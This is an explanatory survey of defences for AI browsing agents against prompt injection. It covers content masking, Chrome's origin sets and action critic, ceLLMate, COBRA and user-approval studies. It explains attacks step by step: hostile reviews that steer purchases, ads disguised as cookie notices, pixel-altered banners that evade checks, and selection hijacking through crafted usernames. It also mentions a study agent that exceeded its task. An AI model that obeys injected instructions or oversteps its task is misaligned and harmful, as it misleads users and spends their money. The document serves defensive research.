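| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

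Attackers can choose where to write, so an error rate of 7% or 10%, which might be acceptable if they wrote in random places, is too high. If the labels miss usernames, for example, an attacker can register a username that contains an instruction, and the planner will read it wherever the name appears. The guarantee holds only if no untrusted text reaches the planner, so a single missed group breaks it. The Reddit result is encouraging, but it applies only to the tested pages and could change when Reddit redesigns them.

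The scoring method may also undercount misses. If the correct label covers a whole post and the model's selector covers only an element inside it, the result still counts as a match. The researchers argue that both hide the same content, but any text in the post outside the smaller element would remain visible.

Masking too much is less dangerous than masking too little. It may hide something useful or force the planner to make extra queries, but it does not expose the planner to an attacker. A site owner could therefore use the model's selectors as a first draft and check mainly for untrusted content they miss.

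### Chrome's boundary around whole sites

Google's Chrome uses a coarser boundary, the origin, which needs no labels inside the page. An origin is a web address's protocol, domain and port, and browsers already separate content by it. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one origin cannot read or change a page from another, so a malicious site in one tab cannot read a bank account in the next. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that an agent with access to both sites can carry information between them if it obeys an injected instruction.

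Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a defence called Agent Origin Sets for Chrome's Gemini-based agent. It keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent can only read content from origins on the read-only list, but it can also click and type on those on the read-writable list. The planner can propose new origins, but a separate gating function that is not exposed to untrusted web content decides whether they are relevant to the task. If an iframe comes from an origin on neither list, the browser does not show it to the model. On the marketplace page, this would hide an advertisement in such an iframe from the model.

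The other defence, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that approves or rejects each action the planner proposes. It receives only metadata describing the action, not the page itself. If it rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user. Like the shielded evaluators in the 2024 tests, the critic has no direct contact with the attacker's content. But the planner has read the page, so an attacker can still influence which actions the planner proposes.

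Neither defence keeps the marketplace's reviews away from the planner. The marketplace has to be on the read-writable list so that the agent can add the glasses to the cart. The reviews are part of a page from that origin, so the browser lets the model read them along with the menus and buttons. Parker describes the planner as "inherently vulnerable" to injections because it reads untrusted web content.

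Suppose a review tells the agent to choose a particular seller's glasses. The agent opens that listing and clicks "Add to cart", which the origin lists allow. The critic receives an action that seems to serve the user's request to buy reading glasses. Parker does not specify what the metadata contains. If it included the price, the critic might reject the action, but it would have no access to the cheaper pair on another page.

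An instruction to email the user's address to a stranger would probably fail. Webmail is irrelevant to the errand, so the gating function should block access to it, and the critic should reject the message.

Chrome also uses a classifier to check each page for injections, and the agent is supposed to ask the user before it completes a purchase or sends a message. A user who reads the purchase request carefully might notice the wrong glasses. When the model writes a web address, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public one, because an agent could otherwise leak private data by putting it in the address.

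The first version of Agent Origin Sets simplified the full design by tracking only the read-writable list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini in January and February 2026 and found that it read iframes from other origins when asked about a page. They concluded that an injection could use Chrome's agent to steal data from another origin or act on it, but the model refused the one simple injection they tried. They also considered it unclear how Chrome judges an origin's relevance and how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

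### What Google has changed since December 2025

Google's later descriptions add more layers, but none hides a stranger's review while leaving the rest of the shop's page visible. In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was adjusting the defences in response to real use and had built more collections of test attacks. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described a critic that sees only metadata and an agent that can use only origins relevant to its task. Employers could also extend their rules against moving confidential data to cover agents.

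By November 2026, Google had described another set of defences for Gemini's agents in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*. Classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the planner reads them, and fixed rules limit which addresses the agent can open or send information to. A classifier might stop a hostile review from reaching the planner, but only if it recognises the review as hostile. Google acknowledges that no detector catches every injection, so it added the fixed rules.

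Google also built a closed copy of the web to test auto browse, Chrome's browsing agent. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, the copy contains thousands of simulated websites, which the agent reaches at the real sites' addresses so that it is less likely to suspect a test. Engineers can try attacks there safely, but the copy does not change what the agent can read on a real shop's page.

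Google's help page for users, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, is more cautious. It warns that the agent can use sites where the user is signed in and that the safeguards do not guarantee protection. It calls monitoring by the user the most important protection, which demands a lot of users because the feature is meant to save their attention.

### Limiting what the agent can do on a site

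In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) consider Chrome's choice between reading and full access too coarse. Their system controls the requests that the browser sends to a website's server and hides none of the page. Such a request usually has a fixed meaning, unlike a click at a given position. On GitLab, for example, a request to one address adds a login key to the user's account, whichever click or keystroke caused it.

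The system works in four steps:

1. The site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a list of the requests that matter for security and the action each one performs, such as "ViewCart" or "PlaceOrder". They or another trusted party also write policies that allow these actions, forbid them or set conditions on them.
2. The user enters a task. A language model that sees only the task and the policies selects the sites involved and the smallest set of policies the task needs.
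3. The user reviews the selection and confirms it.
4. A browser extension checks each request and blocks any that the selected policies do not allow.

If the user asks for reading glasses under $50, the policies might let the agent view products, change the cart and place one order of up to $50. Without the one-order limit, the agent could place several orders of $49. The user also has to name the shop. If the request is just "buy reading glasses", the system grants no access because it can't determine which site the user means.

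Meng and colleagues tested how accurately three models chose policies for 209 tasks involving shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites. The models selected exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of site. On 32 shopping tasks that also needed values such as price limits, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. Some mistakes gave the agent more permissions than it needed, so the user's review in step 3 matters.

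For the security test, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full control of the agent. They wrote scripts that directly attempted WASP's 12 goals on GitLab. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote one, so the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. The system blocked all 12 attempts. This is stronger evidence than a test with injected text, where an attack can fail just because the model ignores the injection.

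However, all 12 goals required actions that the policies did not allow. The test did not include WASP's forum attacks, in which the agent posts a harmful comment. Posting comments is a legitimate action on a forum, and the system does not check the content of comments. It also does not track whether untrusted text caused a request.

Meng and colleagues state that their system blocks attacks that manipulate what is on the screen, because it does not use the screen to interpret actions. However, it blocks these attacks only if the misled agent's click leads to a forbidden request. If a review persuades the agent to buy the attacker's $45 glasses instead of a $20 pair, the order goes through because it is within the $50 limit.

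The checks are fast, adding 7.25% to the time needed to load a series of GitLab pages when the sitemap had 100 entries and 15% when it had 300. The bigger drawback is having to write the sitemap and keep it up to date. If a sitemap is incomplete, the agent may be no safer than it would be without the system. The prototype also does not cover WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the approach depends on correct policies and places a burden on web developers.

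### One hostile review, four defences

The table compares how each defence, used alone, should respond to three instructions in a review on the marketplace's own page. The entries are predictions based on the defences' designs, not test results.

| Instruction in the review | Masking with correct labels | Agent Origin Sets | User Alignment Critic | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the user's address to a stranger | The planner never reads it | Should block the webmail site | Should reject the action | Blocks the webmail site |
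| Change the delivery address in the user's account | The planner never reads it | Allow it | Should reject the action | Blocks it, unless the task needs that permission |
| Add the attacker's glasses to the cart | The planner never reads it | Allow it | May approve the action | Allows it |

Masking is the only one of the four that removes the instruction itself, so only masking reliably handles the third case. But if the review has no label, the planner reads the instruction, and masking does not stop the resulting action. Limits on requests would still apply, because they do not depend on what the planner has read.

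A developer could therefore combine the labels with ceLLMate. If a label were missing, ceLLMate would still block the email and usually the change of address, although the agent might buy the wrong glasses. Neither research team tested this combination, and using it would require a site's developers to maintain both the labels and the sitemap.

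## What can an attacker still do once the entry points are isolated?

An attacker whose words never reach the planner can still cause it to receive false answers to its queries. CaMeL-NOVA and masking both rely on a quarantined model for facts the planner cannot see, and that model reads whatever the attacker wrote.

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a fixed plan guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a new branch, though the data may still affect which existing branch the agent takes. For example, an attacker can corrupt the data flow without changing the control flow by using a listing to make the quarantined model falsely report that a cheaper pair of glasses is out of stock. The agent then follows its plan and moves on to the next pair.

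### Paths that the planner has already written

Each yes/no answer selects one of two branches, so n answers can select among at most 2ⁿ paths, all written by the planner. The simplified plan for the reading glasses has three yes/no questions: whether a cookie notice is visible, whether the search worked and whether a product page opened. Three answers allow at most 2³ = 8 paths, but this plan has only six because it stops after a failed search, before the last question.

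An average CaMeL-NOVA plan has about 24 branches that depend on a model's output, so it has at most about 16.8 million (2²⁴) paths. Nobody could inspect them all, but a person could read the roughly 41 function calls that make up those paths.

Limiting the paths an agent can take does not limit how much harm an attacker can do. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a supplier if the supplier's message confirms delivery. The agent answers one question and then either pays or doesn't, so a single false "yes" is enough to make it pay for goods that never arrived.

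The formula also leaves out answers other than yes or no. When a plan needs a button's location, the quarantined model returns coordinates, and a 1,280 by 800 pixel screenshot has 1,024,000 possible positions. The attacker may influence where the agent clicks, even though the planner decides that it will click.

Foerster and colleagues worked out what a plan must already contain before an attacker can reach various goals.

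| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | A search for a common element, such as a cookie notice | One |
| Make the user's task fail | Any search that the attacker can misdirect | One |
| Redirect a payment or a form | A step that submits it | At least two that fit together |
| Leak private data | A step that reads the data and a later step that sends something | At least two |
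| Add an action that the plan lacks | – | Impossible |

By this reasoning, an attacker can cause the worst outcomes only if the agent's task is already sensitive and the attacker does more work. But most shopping tasks end in a payment, so a shopping agent's task is often sensitive.

### An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice

Foerster and colleagues tested Branch Steering with two attacks on CaMeL-NOVA. Many of CaMeL-NOVA's browsing plans include a step to close a cookie notice. They made an advertisement look like such a notice, and the quarantined model returned the advertisement's position. The agent clicked on it and landed on a page the attacker controlled. A longer variant reached the attacker's page through another website.

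The researchers then added two checks. In one, a separate model compared the proposed click with the page's DOM. In the other, a second vision-language model from a different company compared the first model's answer with the screenshot.

The DOM check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used a standard advertising format, in which the DOM labels the space as an advertisement. It failed when the advertiser could supply HTML, because the attacker's code replaced that label. The second model flagged 5 of 10 of these HTML attacks.

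Neither check stopped a variant that altered the pixels of a banner. The user had asked for a database of natural products, but the agent clicked a link to one particular drug, and the quarantined model gave a plausible reason for the choice. The link was a real part of the page, so the checks did not flag it. The researchers computed this banner with full access to the quarantined model's parameters and demonstrated it on a single page, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how often an attacker could exploit it.

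Some of the disguised advertisements failed because the plan searched specifically for a button, which those advertisements could not contain. Narrower questions in the plan may therefore make such attacks harder, although the researchers leave this as an idea for future defences.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Each check also raised false alarms on 3 of 8 harmless Chrome tasks in up to five attempts, usually because it flagged a real cookie notice as fake. Making the checks less sensitive would have let more attacks through.

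False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 browsing task in 100 meets a disguised advertisement, and a check catches half of the attacks but also stops three eighths of the harmless tasks. In 10,000 tasks, the check would raise 50 correct alarms and about 3,710 false ones, so only 1 alarm in 75 would be real. A user would soon ignore the alarms. Eight tasks are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, but even a rate of 5% would produce about ten false alarms for every real one.

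Larger tests of injection detectors show the same tension. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 38,675 pairs of attacked and harmless pages, built mainly from injections on live websites. Even strong detectors wrongly flagged many of the harmless pages, and models sometimes followed injections that they could correctly identify. Data-flow attacks are probably even harder to detect, since they may contain no instruction, only false data such as a wrong price that looks like any other.

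The checks are expensive too. On 17 tasks, they raised the cost of running CaMeL-NOVA from $5.40 to $18.37.

### Choosing the wrong item from a list

A planner that works from a masked page often has to choose an item whose name it cannot read. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes how an attacker can exploit this, which it calls selection hijacking.

Suppose a GitLab user asks the agent to invite Marko to the project "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the planner, so it has the quarantined model check them in order and picks the first one reported as a match. If an attacker's project comes earlier in the list and tricks the quarantined model into reporting a match, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. A user might also ask the agent to give a colleague access to a project. If an attacker has registered a username that begins like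 the colleague's, both appear in the search results, and the agent may give the attacker access.

The researchers found these cases by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could dictate every answer from the quarantined model. Most of the attacks it proposed only wasted the agent's time, for example by reporting that a successful action had failed. Only these two threatened security. The exercise assumed control over the answers, so it shows what could happen but doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed. A real attacker would have to guess the user's task and fit a misleading message into a project name or username.

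As a remedy, the researchers suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel before choosing one. The real "dotfiles" project should also produce a yes, so two matches for a unique name would be a sign of tampering. They did not test this check, and it would not suit every task. Several sellers on a marketplace may offer the same reading glasses, so multiple matches would be normal there. A search for the lowest price would select one seller even if that seller's price were false, so the check would miss the deception. An attacker could also create a double match on purpose to stop the task.

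For an exact name, ordinary code could compare the hidden text with "dotfiles" character by character, which would leave no model to mislead.

### Two hostile reviews out of fifty

An attacker can also try to skew a summary of many people's opinions. Suppose the planner wants to know what 50 customers thought of the glasses. If the quarantined model reads all 50 reviews in one call, a single hostile review containing an instruction to call the product excellent could determine the whole summary, regardless of the other 49.

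The masking design instead sends each review to the quarantined model in a separate call. If each call returns a score from 1 to 5 and m of the n reviews are hostile, the mean can shift by at most

m × (5 − 1) / n.

Two hostile reviews out of 50 can shift the mean score by at most 2 × 4 / 50 = 0.16. That happens only if both receive a 5 when an honest reading would have given them a 1, or the reverse.

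A hostile review then has no more influence than an ordinary fake review, which needs no injection. This is much better than the joint reading, but a shift of 0.16 in the mean rating could still decide between two pairs of glasses rated 4.3 and 4.4. A seller who controlled ten of the 50 reviews could shift the mean by up to 0.8.

The idea comes from work on models that answer questions from retrieved documents. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), the model reads groups of passages in isolation and software combines the results, which limits the influence of any malicious passage. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) extends this to documents with different weights. In a worked example where malicious documents hold a tenth of the weight, the method gives a robust answer with at least 97.86% probability. These guarantees hold only if most of the material is not malicious. Combining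 separate readings also works better for producing a score than for writing a detailed summary, because some methods of combining them lose information in longer answers.

### Rules on sensitive actions

A rule can limit the effects of a false answer without having to detect that it is false. This is easiest with typed tools such as "send email", because the rule can check their named fields.

Strict data-flow rules can block a lot of legitimate work, however. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent on AgentDojo with a planner that commits to its plan first. Without data-flow rules, four attacks succeeded (about 0.4%). Rules that kept untrusted data out of more trusted tools stopped those four as well, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. About half of the runs ended because the plan broke a rule, typically by using one tool's untrusted output as input to another. Paying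 a bill requires this, since the amount and account number come from the bill.

A click has no recipient or amount to check. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues concluded that any data-flow defence for such agents would have to be probabilistic, like their two checks. By October, some of the same researchers had found a partial way round this. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, describe COBRA, which applies its rules to the web request that a click causes. This is also how ceLLMate works, but COBRA ties the permissions to the plan:

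1. The planner writes a branching plan from the user's request and from descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Before the agent sees any page, the planner adds limits to each branch, such as the sites it may contact and the values it may send.
3. A quarantined model reads the screen, and the software uses its answers to choose a branch.
4. The software checks every web request and tool call against that branch's limits. If the limits allow an order for $40, it blocks one for $80.
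5. When the agent leaves the branch, its permissions expire.

The researchers also built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to medication doses. Its attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against an agent with a separate planner and no data-flow rules. Separating the planner gave little protection against attacks designed to use branches already in the plan. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the separate-planner agent's performance on harmless tasks.

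The 0% mainly shows that COBRA enforces its own limits correctly, since an attack counts as successful when a harmful action breaks the limits that apply at that point. The same team also built both the benchmark and the defence. The 89.5% came from an agent whose quarantined model has only 7 billion parameters. A stronger model might be harder to fool, but that would not help when the page contains a false statement and the model reports it accurately.

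In tests on WASP, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded when COBRA had only a list of the sites the agent could contact. All 14 used forbidden operations on a permitted site. When COBRA had a description of each site's operations, none of the 19 succeeded, but few sites publish such descriptions today. Two further attacks depended on the wording of a comment the agent was allowed to post, which rules about sites and operations cannot check.

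A price limit can fail even with a good description, because some shops' checkout requests contain only item numbers. COBRA then has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or review might show a false one. COBRA's rules also do not cover programs that send email or write files without using a web request or an approved tool.

Planning without seeing the screen still reduces performance. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 desktop tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA, with up to five attempts at each task.

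### What confirmation asks of the user

Software can also ask the user to approve each sensitive action. This could work well for the invitation to Marko if the request shows the project's real name. But to check that the reading glasses are the cheapest, the user would have to repeat much of the search to learn the other sellers' prices.

People also stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

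Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the testers were not protecting their own projects, but other research points the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do.

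Rules set in advance could reduce the number of approval prompts, but people seem reluctant to commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. One group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions in this group, 133 of which the participants had personally approved. The group blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. No attacker caused the overreach in this study, but users would have much the same task in spotting actions that an attacker had caused.

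More effort from the user does not reliably solve the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's code but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display of a browsing agent's work. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

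Asking users to approve a plan before it runs may make better use of their attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security. Users can also review a CaMeL-NOVA plan before it runs, but these plans average 213 lines of code, and few shoppers would read one.

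COBRA asks the user only for sensitive values that the task needs and that neither the request nor an approved source supplies, such as the recipient of a payment. It asks while writing the plan, before the attacker's content can influence the question, and the user probably knows the answer. The user can set a spending limit for the reading glasses in the same way, but can't say in advance which pair is the cheapest, so the agent still has to rely on what the sellers claim.
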